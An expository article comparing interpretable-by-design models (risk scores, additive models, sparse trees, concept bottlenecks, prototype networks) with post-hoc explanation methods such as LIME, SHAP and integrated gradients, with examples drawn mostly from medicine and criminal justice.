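# Building transparency constraints into training objectives versus explaining models after training

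## The two approaches and the argument between them

Interpretability is the area of machine learning research that studies how people can understand what a predictive model does. There are two broad approaches. One is to restrict the model during training so that a person, such as a doctor, can follow the steps it computes. Such a model is called transparent, and those steps are its explanation. The other is to train whichever model predicts best and then explain it without changing it, which is called post-hoc explanation.

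Post-hoc explanation exists because many good predictors are black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for a function too complicated for anyone to understand and for a function that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, seems to be a black box only because it is secret. Its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it.

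Researchers have not agreed on what it means to "understand" a model. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model is interpretable to a user if the user, starting from the same inputs in familiar terms, reaches the same results as the model. By that test, a model can be interpretable to a cardiologist but not to the patient, or interpretable on some inputs but not on others.

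### Models, training and accuracy

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means choosing those numbers to make a training objective, or loss function, as small as possible. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are on examples with known answers. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual loss on one patient is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is about 0.1 if the model gave that outcome 90%, and 2.3 if it gave it 10%, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss.

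Nothing in this measure favours a readable model. A transparency constraint changes that, either by narrowing the set of formulas open to training or by adding a penalty:

$$\text{objective} = \text{average loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much extra loss the designer will accept for a simpler model. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) gives an objective of this form for medical models.

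Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a non-linear function to it, and the network can have millions of weights. A person can understand a logistic regression with ten inputs, but can hardly understand one with a thousand.

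Clinical studies mostly report performance as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC does not show that a model has learned any medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of its images and the other in 1.2%. Ranking the patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

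### Explaining a finished model

Most post-hoc methods produce attributions, which are scores representing each input's contribution to a prediction. The simplest methods use the gradient of the output with respect to each input, which is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from the linear case, where a class score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradients are the weights of that function. Plotting their sizes pixel by pixel gives a saliency map, which tends to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, takes gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Its heatmaps are coarser but, according to *Introduction to Computer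 Vision* (2026), tend to separate the classes better.

Plain gradients fail where a function goes flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-input function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, begins at a reference input that stands for the absence of the features (for images, usually a black picture; the literature often calls it a baseline). It moves in a straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and accumulates the gradient on the way:

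$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a reference input of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output. With several inputs, the scores add up to the difference between the prediction at $x$ and the prediction at $x'$. Several sets of axioms single out this method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

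LIME requires only the ability to run the model, not access to its gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. They then make thousands of copies with random parts hidden, run the model on each, and fit a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The small model's weights are the explanation. In their illustration, a patient's sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, while the absence of fatigue counts against it.

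*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 10%. Knowing only a patient's age moves the prediction to 20%, knowing only that the patient smokes moves it to 14%, and knowing both moves it to 40%. If age is added first, age gets 10 points and smoking gets 20. If smoking is added first, smoking gets 4 and age gets 26. SHAP averages over all the orders, so age gets 18 points and smoking gets 12, which add up to the 30-point rise from the average. Ten features can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so in practice the software approximates.

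Integrated gradients and SHAP are both backed by theorems, but they can disagree about the same prediction. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 in the reference case and are 1 and 3 in the actual case. Integrated gradients assigns the entire output to the first input. SHAP, which averages over the orders in which inputs can be added, splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective. All of these methods except the plain gradient also require a choice about how to represent a missing feature. LIME greys out patches of an image. SHAP fills gaps with values from other patients, often assuming that features vary independently, which can give one patient a child's weight and a pensioner's blood pressure.

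### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can misrepresent the model and still seem correct to a doctor. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it.

Suppose a hospital buys a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. In the training data, technicians used a portable scanner for the sickest patients. The scanner left a mark in the corner of the image, and the network's output depends mainly on that mark. The software also displays a heatmap, which highlights the lower lung. A radiologist will find this persuasive because they would look there too. The heatmap is plausible but unfaithful, and the hospital would be better off without it because it removes the doubt that might have led someone to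 check the network.

The case is invented, but it draws on real findings. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system that an X-ray came from, and it was right on 99.95% of the images from one system. Heatmaps helped in that study by drawing attention to the corners of the image, where technicians place a metal token. They also showed that covering the token would help little, because in a sample of 100 images, on average about 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

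Asking experts whether an explanation looks right measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject user performance as a test of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to rely on the model when content words are highlighted and would make better decisions, though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Researchers instead test faithfulness indirectly. They erase the supposedly important inputs and see whether the prediction changes, or they check whether two models with identical predictions receive identical explanations. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because these tests rest on different assumptions and their results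 can vary from task to task.

### The case for transparent models

Rudin's argument comes down to four premises, and they do not stand or fall together.

She argues that post-hoc explanations are not faithful to the models they explain. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be a readable model that could replace it. So every explanation of a real black box is wrong for some inputs, and the user does not know which. Even an explanation that matches the black box's predictions may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a fitted model can use race even if the original uses only the other two. She also argues that saliency maps leave out too much, and shows an image for which nearly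 the same map serves as evidence for both "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

The logical part of this argument applies only to explanations that are themselves stand-in models, like LIME's. A gradient is an exact fact about the model, not an approximation of it, though it may not be the fact the user wanted. An explanation of a single prediction can also be right without covering other predictions, and Ribeiro and colleagues claimed only this local fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that any explanation loses information. They infer that every method will have counterexamples, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is on particular models and inputs. Theorems can help answer that question, as can experiments in which the researchers already know what the model depends on.

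Her next premise is that transparent models explain themselves faithfully. For small models this is almost true by definition. One of her examples consists entirely of a rule that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and predicts no arrest for everyone else. She extends the claim to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images. The claim is less secure for these networks, because the network also learns how to measure similarity, and a reader sees only the matched pictures. Built-in explanations therefore need the same tests as post-hoc ones, and Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim in need of proof. Researchers had made that claim about attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set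 how much each word draws on the others, until later experiments cast doubt on it.

In practice, the argument depends mostly on its premise about accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, and says she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as ages, diagnoses and counts of prior arrests. Her theoretical reason is that where many different models predict about equally well (a Rashomon set), some of them are probably readable. Her practical reason comes from predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the models, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it brought significant improvements. Still, saying that a trade-off isn't necessary is weaker than saying there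 usually isn't one, and only comparisons of both kinds of model on the same patients can establish the stronger claim. Those comparisons need care because researchers tend to tune their own method harder than its rivals, which can favor a simple model as easily as a complex one. Rudin blames this uneven tuning on the publishing culture of machine learning, in which journals and conferences often reject papers that report little or no gain.

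Finally, people need faithful explanations to decide well. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who cannot see how the score is calculated may not know to consider it separately. The score also needs more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all defendants have at least one error in their file, and nobody can spot it from the score. The claim that people need faithful explanations is about human behaviour, so the evidence has to come from studies that measure whether people make the right decisions with and without explanations.

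From these premises she argues that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. As she read European data protection law in 2018, it required only an explanation and left unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate. Her rule would put the burden on the seller, and she suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they then release to the public. She admits that applying the rule too broadly could drive companies out of areas where machine learning would help. Compliance is also hard to prove, because failing to find an equally accurate transparent model does not show that none exists. Her weaker proposal avoids this problem by requiring whoever introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Because the main rule applies only when performance is equal,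 how often it applies depends almost entirely on the accuracy premise.

### The case for explaining models afterwards

Lundberg and Lee, who built one of the post-hoc tools, write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But they started from the observation that on large modern datasets the most accurate model is often one that even experts struggle to interpret. This is partly because the best formula in a restricted set can never have a lower training loss than the best formula in a larger set that contains it. On new patients, the restriction may not reduce accuracy, and may even improve it by preventing the model from fitting noise, so its effect has to be measured. Bektaş and Gönen, who side with Rudin, grant that the simple scoring systems of traditional medicine may lack accuracy on complex data. Transparent models also take more work to build. Rudin herself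 says that the optimisation problems are computationally hard and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build such models.

For some tasks, it is unclear what a readable model would look like. A transparent network has to base its predictions on variables that people have names for, but a radiograph or a genome may contain predictive patterns that nobody has named. Rudin concedes that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability, but says designers can choose one for each application. Post-hoc tools are also limited when they lack the terms to describe a pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME, which explains image classifications in terms of patches, cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint is not confined to any particular patch.

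Post-hoc methods can also explain models that already exist. A hospital that licenses a diagnostic network cannot retrain it, and a regulator comparing products from five companies needs a method that works on all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME for this situation. In one demonstration, they applied it to a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Even an imperfect explanation could reveal that the classifier was useless outside that dataset. Rudin sets a higher standard for explanations that a judge or doctor uses to act on a single case, and much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different uses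 in mind. However, LIME requires running the model thousands of times and gradient methods require its internals, so an owner can block both by refusing access.

A more radical objection from medical ethics is that patients need models with tested performance, and that a general demand for explanation can hurt patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Treatments with persuasive explanations, on the other hand, have done damage. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until trials showed the theory was false. An experienced clinician's judgement is often just as opaque as a network, and harder to audit. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because it is readable means accepting missed diagnoses in exchange for a feeling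 of understanding. That feeling may itself mislead, since a readable model shows associations that readers can easily mistake for causes. One pneumonia model gave asthmatics a low risk of death, which was correct under existing care because hospitals treated them aggressively, but it would have been dangerous to treat them less on the basis of that prediction. The proposed alternative, which resembles drug regulation, is to approve a model for a stated use, test it against standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it.

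How well this works depends on the testing. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third. A test on outside data revealed the problem without any explanation of the model, as the objection would predict, but a hospital that tested only on images like the training data would have missed it. Defenders of transparency also reply that a patient's outcome depends on what the clinician does with a prediction. A somewhat less accurate model could therefore lead to better care if doctors can tell when to overrule it. Finding out whether they can requires studies that measure the decisions of doctor and model together, because the model's AUC alone can't show this.

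## How a transparency constraint enters the training objective

A rule that prefers transparent models is only useful if people can train them. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the objective of loss plus penalty in a more general form, with an explicit constraint:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}(f, z_i) + \lambda \times \text{penalty}(f) \quad \text{subject to a constraint on } f$$

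Here $z_i$ holds one patient's inputs and outcome, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models that training can choose from. An architectural constraint builds transparency into $\mathcal{F}$ itself, for instance by allowing only decision trees, or only networks with a certain kind of layer. A hard constraint excludes some members of the class, such as every model with more than five inputs. A soft penalty keeps the whole class but adds a term to the objective that grows with complexity. If a sixth input would lower the average loss from 0.400 to 0.395, the trained model would leave it out when the penalty is 0.01 per input and include it when the penalty is 0.002.

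Limiting the number of inputs and adding a penalty for each input do not always produce the same model. Suppose the best model with one input has a loss of 0.50, the best with two has 0.48 and the best with three has 0.40. A limit of two inputs gives the two-input model, but no penalty per input does. The penalty would have to be below 0.02 for the two-input model to beat the one-input model, and above 0.08 for it to beat the three-input model. A hospital that needs a score with a particular number of inputs should therefore set a limit, although limits usually make the computation harder.

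Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that a penalty only encourages a property around the training examples, while an architecture guarantees it for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. For example, a formula with no term for a patient's postcode cannot use the postcode directly for any patient. A model that was only penalised for using the postcode during training may still use it, so someone has to check whether it does.

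The general form does not specify what to penalise. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) frames the problem as finding the best-performing model at a given level of interpretability. It treats choosing the best few inputs for a linear model and finding the best tree of a given size as cases of this problem, but describes complexity as an incomplete measure of interpretability. Rudin and colleagues say that the right measure depends on the data. Limiting the number of inputs makes sense for a table of ages and diagnoses, but limiting an image classifier to a few pixels would not make it easier to understand.

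### Risk scores

A risk score adds up a few whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. CHADS2, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke. The conversion normally uses the logistic function. For an invented score it might be:

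$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{points} - 4)}}$$

Four points then mean a risk of 50%, three points 27% and five points 73%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Experts used to choose the points in a risk score by judgement, or fit a logistic regression and round its weights. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) explains why rounding works badly. The usual way to get a short list of features is to penalise the sizes of the weights, which shrinks the useful weights along with the useless ones. In the paper's example, rounding turns weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so three features disappear and the strongest counts no more than the third.

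FasterRisk puts the requirements into the training problem instead:

$$\min_{w,\,w_0,\,m}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + \exp\left(-y_i\,\frac{w \cdot x_i + w_0}{m}\right)\right)$$

At most $k$ of the weights $w$ can be nonzero, and each must be a whole number, by default between −5 and 5. The outcome $y_i$ is 1 or −1, and the features are mostly yes-or-no facts. The multiplier $m$ sets how much one point is worth. It affects only the table that converts points into risk, so the user still adds small whole numbers.

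The problem is hard because there are so many possible cards. With 100 candidate features and a limit of five, there are about 75 million sets of five features and 100,000 ways to give each set non-zero points. An earlier program, RiskSLIM, used an exact solver on a similar problem. On the COMPAS data, it reached its 15-minute time limit for any score with more than two features.

FasterRisk gives up exactness for speed. It first ignores the whole-number requirement and looks for a good logistic regression with at most $k$ features. It tries each feature alone, keeps the ten best one-feature models, tries adding every remaining feature to each, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this until the models have $k$ features. This beam search assumes that one of the best models of each size contains one of the best models with one fewer feature. That assumption could fail when two measurements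 predict little separately but their difference predicts a great deal.

The algorithm then collects alternative models by replacing one feature with another, refitting the weights and keeping the result if the loss stays within a tolerance. Liu and colleagues call these models almost optimal, but they usually allow a loss up to 30% above the best one, which is loose. The cards in the pool can therefore differ in quality, so a user choosing among them should compare their losses.

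Rounding comes last, and the multiplier makes it much less damaging. Multiplying the weights in the example by 3.45 brings the largest to 5 and the rest to about 3.0, 2.9, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.5. These round to 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which keeps all six features and roughly the right proportions. FasterRisk tries 20 multipliers and, for each, rounds one weight at a time, choosing the weight and direction that do the least harm given the rounding so far. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss added by rounding. The bound depends on $u(1-u)$, where $u$ is the fractional part of a weight, so whole weights add nothing to it and weights halfway between two whole numbers add the most. The theorem doesn't cover the beam search's choice of features, so it doesn't prove that no better card exists.

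One of the resulting cards predicts whether a breast lesion is malignant in patients who had a biopsy. It adds 4 points for an irregular shape, 2 for a spiky margin and 3 for an age of 60 or over, and subtracts 2 for an oval shape and 5 for a sharply defined margin. A 50-year-old with an irregular lesion and neither kind of margin scores 4, which means a 65% risk. Another card from the same data drops the oval shape and adds a point for an age of 45 or over. The two cards have test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859, so a radiologist could reasonably choose between them on medical grounds.

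Blood pressure and most laboratory tests need several thresholds, and FasterRisk counts each threshold as a separate feature. A limit of 40 features could still produce a card that requires 40 different tests. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduces a version called GroupFasterRisk, which groups all the thresholds of one variable and limits the number of groups as well as the number of thresholds. It can also force the score to move in one direction as a variable rises. For example, if none of the features "bilirubin above 1.3", "bilirubin above 4.5" and so on may carry negative points, a higher bilirubin level can never lower the score. Without that rule, a few unusual patients in the training data could lead to a card on which sicker people score lower within some narrow range.

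The main example predicts death in hospital from 15 variables. Age is split into five bands, from 0 points at 45 or under to 13 points above 80, and a total of 67 points means a 50% risk. The scorecard is too large for doctors to memorise as they do CHADS2, but they can still check it. Coarse bands did not hurt performance in this study. Models with 10 bands per variable had an average validation AUC of 0.839, against 0.828 for models with 100, so the extra bands seem mostly to have fitted noise.

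Anyone can read the entire calculation of a risk score and repeat it by hand, but the card does not show why the algorithm chose these features over others. If two blood tests carry nearly the same information, one may get all the points and the other none, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the missing test is unrelated to the outcome. Looking through the other cards in the pool guards against this mistake, because some may use the missing test. The app Riskomon (2024) displays the pool as a deck of cards for this purpose.

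### Additive models

An additive model replaces each variable's points with a curve, and may add a surface for some pairs of variables:

$$\text{log-odds} = \text{constant} + \sum_{\text{variables } a} \text{curve}_a(x_a) + \sum_{\text{chosen pairs } a,b} \text{surface}_{ab}(x_a, x_b)$$

A pair term lets the effect of one variable depend on another, as when a fever matters more in an older patient. Suppose the constant is −2.2, a patient's age adds 0.9, their temperature subtracts 0.1 and the pair term for age and temperature adds 0.4. The total is −1.0, which the logistic function converts into a risk of 27%.

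Statisticians have fitted additive models with smooth curves since the 1980s. The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, fits them with boosted trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes the procedure. The algorithm fits a shallow tree to the current errors, allowing it to split only on the first variable, say age. It adds the tree's output to the age curve, recomputes the errors and moves on to the next variable. It cycles through all the variables this way many times. Because of this cycling, the algorithm tends to divide a shared effect between two correlated variables, when it might otherwise attribute most of the effect to whichever came first. The algorithm also detects useful pairs of variables and fits a surface for each pair. Finally, it repeats the process on different subsamples and averages the curves.

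All the trees for age add up to a single step-shaped curve, which the software stores as a table, so thousands of trees reduce to one graph per variable and one map per pair of variables. Ordinary boosted trees do not reduce this way because each tree can mix several variables. The loss contains no penalty for complexity, and the transparency comes entirely from limiting which variables each tree can use.

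Explainable boosting machines show every contribution to a prediction exactly, but Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the surfaces they plot for pairs of variables are often so irregular that a practitioner cannot check them against what is known about the field. Koike instead proposes an additive model in which every pair term must be a single hump or hollow with an elliptical outline. For each slot in a pair, the network starts with a weighted average of all the variables and gradually sharpens the weights until only one variable remains. It therefore learns which pairs to use as well as where to put the humps and hollows.

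The simpler shapes are somewhat less accurate when interactions are complicated. Koike's model with 15 humps had a typical error of 66 in predicting bicycle rentals, against 49 for an explainable boosting machine with pair terms and 100 for one without them. On three classification datasets, its AUC differed by less than 0.02 from that of the boosting machine with pair terms. Training was sensitive to its starting point, so Koike ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest training loss. Another start might have produced different humps, which matters if a reader takes them as facts about the world and not just about the model.

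Liyanage and Thayasivam apply a constraint one level higher, in the choice of training settings. They scored each candidate income model by its AUC and by a penalty on the difference between the rates at which it predicted high incomes for men and women. In the model they selected, the importance score of sex fell from 0.44 to 0.14, while the AUC stayed at about 0.93. This result illustrates well how much the curves of two equally accurate models can differ. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the change, because the search also drew the penalty's weight at random in each trial, and a trial could score well by drawing a small weight. Even with a lower score for sex, correlated variables such as marital status could now carry the same information.

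### Sparse decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives the same prediction to everyone who reaches the same endpoint, or leaf. The objective for a sparse tree is its error rate plus a charge per leaf:

$$\text{objective} = \frac{\text{number of wrong predictions}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

With 1,000 patients and a charge of 0.01, an additional leaf has to correct at least ten predictions to pay for itself.

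Standard tree software picks the question that helps most at each step and prunes the tree afterwards, rather than minimising this quantity. That can fail even on simple data. Suppose two drugs are safe when taken together or not at all, but either is harmful alone, and the four combinations are equally common. Asking about one drug does not improve the predictions, so a method that looks one question ahead may never make a first split, even though a tree with four leaves would predict every case correctly.

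Searching for the best tree avoids this trap, and the penalty per leaf makes the search feasible. If the best tree so far has an objective of 0.15, the search can ignore every tree with 15 or more leaves, because at 0.01 each the leaf penalties alone would add up to at least 0.15. It can also stop splitting any leaf that has fewer than ten wrong predictions, since correcting them all would lower the objective by less than the penalty for an extra leaf. Such rules let an algorithm discard huge numbers of trees without examining them and still prove that none was better. The problem remains hard when there are many features and possible thresholds, and Rudin and colleagues list the optimisation of sparse trees as the first of their ten technical challenges for the field. Xin and colleagues (2022), whom Liu and colleagues cite, went beyond finding one best tree and explored the whole Rashomon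 set of sparse trees.

Like a risk score, a tree is readable in full. It handles complicated combinations of variables more naturally than a points system, but its predictions are coarse. A split at 65 may give patients aged 64 and 66 very different predicted risks, and the tree doesn't show that training on a slightly different sample might have put the split at 60 or used another variable.

### Concept bottlenecks

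None of these methods works directly on an image, where a single pixel means nothing. A concept bottleneck gets round this by making a network pass every prediction through a layer of variables that have names. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea of this kind that ordinary deep networks had overtaken in accuracy. Their network for knee X-rays estimates ten features that radiologists grade, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and then computes the severity of arthritis from those ten numbers alone. Converting an existing network is simple. The designer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a loss for each unit's error:

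$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Here $g$ turns the image $x_i$ into concept estimates, $f$ turns the estimates into a prediction, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $c_{ij}$ is the grade a person gave to concept $j$. Minimising both parts together is called joint training. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the concept grades barely affect training and the result is an ordinary network.

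In sequential training, the designer trains $g$ on the concepts first, then trains $f$ on $g$'s estimates without changing $g$. In independent training, $f$ learns from the grades people gave, but in use it receives $g$'s estimates. If the training data labels each bone spur only as yes or no, $f$ never receives a value like 0.6 during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports that independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to predict worse, and it builds its own classifier on sequential training as a compromise.

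Koh and colleagues also trained networks to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour. Joint training had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training does better than independent training because errors in the final prediction can change the concept estimates, but this also means that a unit labelled "wing colour" can come to carry other information that helps to identify the species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported this problem, called leakage, in jointly trained models that had a single concept but predicted more than that concept alone could explain.

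The way a concept is labelled can weaken its meaning before training starts. To remove noise from the bird data, Koh and colleagues assigned each attribute by majority vote within a species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every photograph of a crow gets the label "black wings", even if its wings are out of sight. A network can then score well on the attribute by recognising the crow from its beak and predicting the usual wing colour for crows. The knee data don't have this problem because radiologists graded each image separately.

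The main benefit of a bottleneck is that people can edit it. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that value, and the model recomputes the severity. In an ordinary network with an added list of concepts, changing an item on the list doesn't change the prediction. Editing a bottleneck shows how the model responds, but not what would happen to the patient if a spur went away.

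How much of the model a person can understand depends on $f$. For the birds, $f$ was a single weighted sum, so a reader can see how much each attribute contributed. For the knees, $f$ was a small three-layer neural network, which a radiologist can probe by editing values but cannot follow by hand. In both cases, the step from pixels to concepts stays opaque. The method also needs people to label the concepts in the training data, which in medicine takes many hours of specialists' time.

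A concept bottleneck makes predictions far easier to check. Barbiero and colleagues argued in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that a prediction can feasibly be verified when a small set of concepts contains all the input information relevant to that prediction. Testing every possible input to a function of 100 black-or-white pixels would take about $10^{30}$ trials, compared with 1,024 for a function of ten yes-or-no concepts.

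### Prototype networks

A prototype network needs no concept labels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed one called ProtoPNet, a part-matching bird classifier of the kind that Rudin defends. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of numbers. Each species has ten prototypes, which are lists of the same length. For each prototype, the network finds the closest cell in the grid and converts the distance into a similarity score:

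$$\text{similarity} = \max_{\text{cells } z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z - p\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The score is high when the cell $z$ and the prototype $p$ nearly coincide, and it falls towards zero as they move apart. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. The last layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species.

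Two extra terms in the objective shape the comparison:

$$\text{average classification loss} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

Clst, the clustering cost, is the average squared distance between a training image's best-matching cell and the nearest prototype of its own species. Minimising it gives every image at least one part close to one of its own species' prototypes. Sep, the separation cost, is the negative of the same distance measured to the nearest prototype of any other species, so minimising it moves images away from the wrong prototypes. During this stage the last layer's weights stay fixed, initially at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. Resemblance to another species' prototype therefore lowers the correct species' score, which discourages prototypes that many species share.

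At this point the prototypes are still arbitrary lists of numbers that nobody can look at. The second stage replaces each one with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so every prototype now corresponds to a part of a real photograph that the software can display. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes move only a short distance in this step, the score of the correct species can fall only by a limited amount. A third stage retrains only the last layer.

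A reader can see which part of the new image matched which training patch, how strong the match was and how much it counted, but not why the learned measure of similarity scored the two as alike. A match might rest on colour, shape or texture, and a rectangular patch often contains several of these. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on such networks and found this problem unsolved. In one example, a related network gave similarities between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that look quite different to people. Other prototypes matched the background, and in medical images many were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

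The number of prototypes is also a problem, since ten for each of 200 species makes 2,000, many of them near-duplicates. Later designs share prototypes between classes, prune them or penalise their number, but according to the survey there is no known way to find the right number. Some researchers display several patches for each prototype to narrow down what it might mean. One network, LucidPPN, shows how much colour contributed, but not shape or texture. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does not use gradient descent to learn prototypes. Instead, it clusters the features that a large pretrained vision model computes for each class and uses the clusters as prototypes, so that different prototypes stand for different parts of the object. This addresses duplication more than meaning, because a person still has to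 guess what the features in each cluster have in common.

### Penalties on explanations

The networks so far have special layers. Another approach leaves the network alone and penalises an explanation of it during training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used gradients, which post-hoc methods compute anyway. An expert marks the inputs that should not matter, and training penalises the network for being sensitive to them:

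$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2} + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

$A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert marked input $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives class $k$. The last term is a common penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues penalise large gradients on irrelevant inputs but do not reward large gradients on relevant ones, because a network that gives one class a high probability can rightly have small gradients everywhere.

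Ross and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network without the penalty reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test, compared with 96% in the test when there were no squares. Gradients and LIME both highlighted the square, and the researchers report that penalising sensitivity to it overcame the problem. Marking every image may not be necessary. In a simpler experiment with two equally good rules, they switched the network from one rule to the other by marking about 5% of the images, or 0.2% if every training batch included some marked images.

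When nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant, researchers can use the same penalty to train several networks that are accurate for different reasons. They train one network, mark the inputs with the largest gradients, and train another with a penalty on its gradients for those inputs. They repeat this until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert can then choose among the networks.

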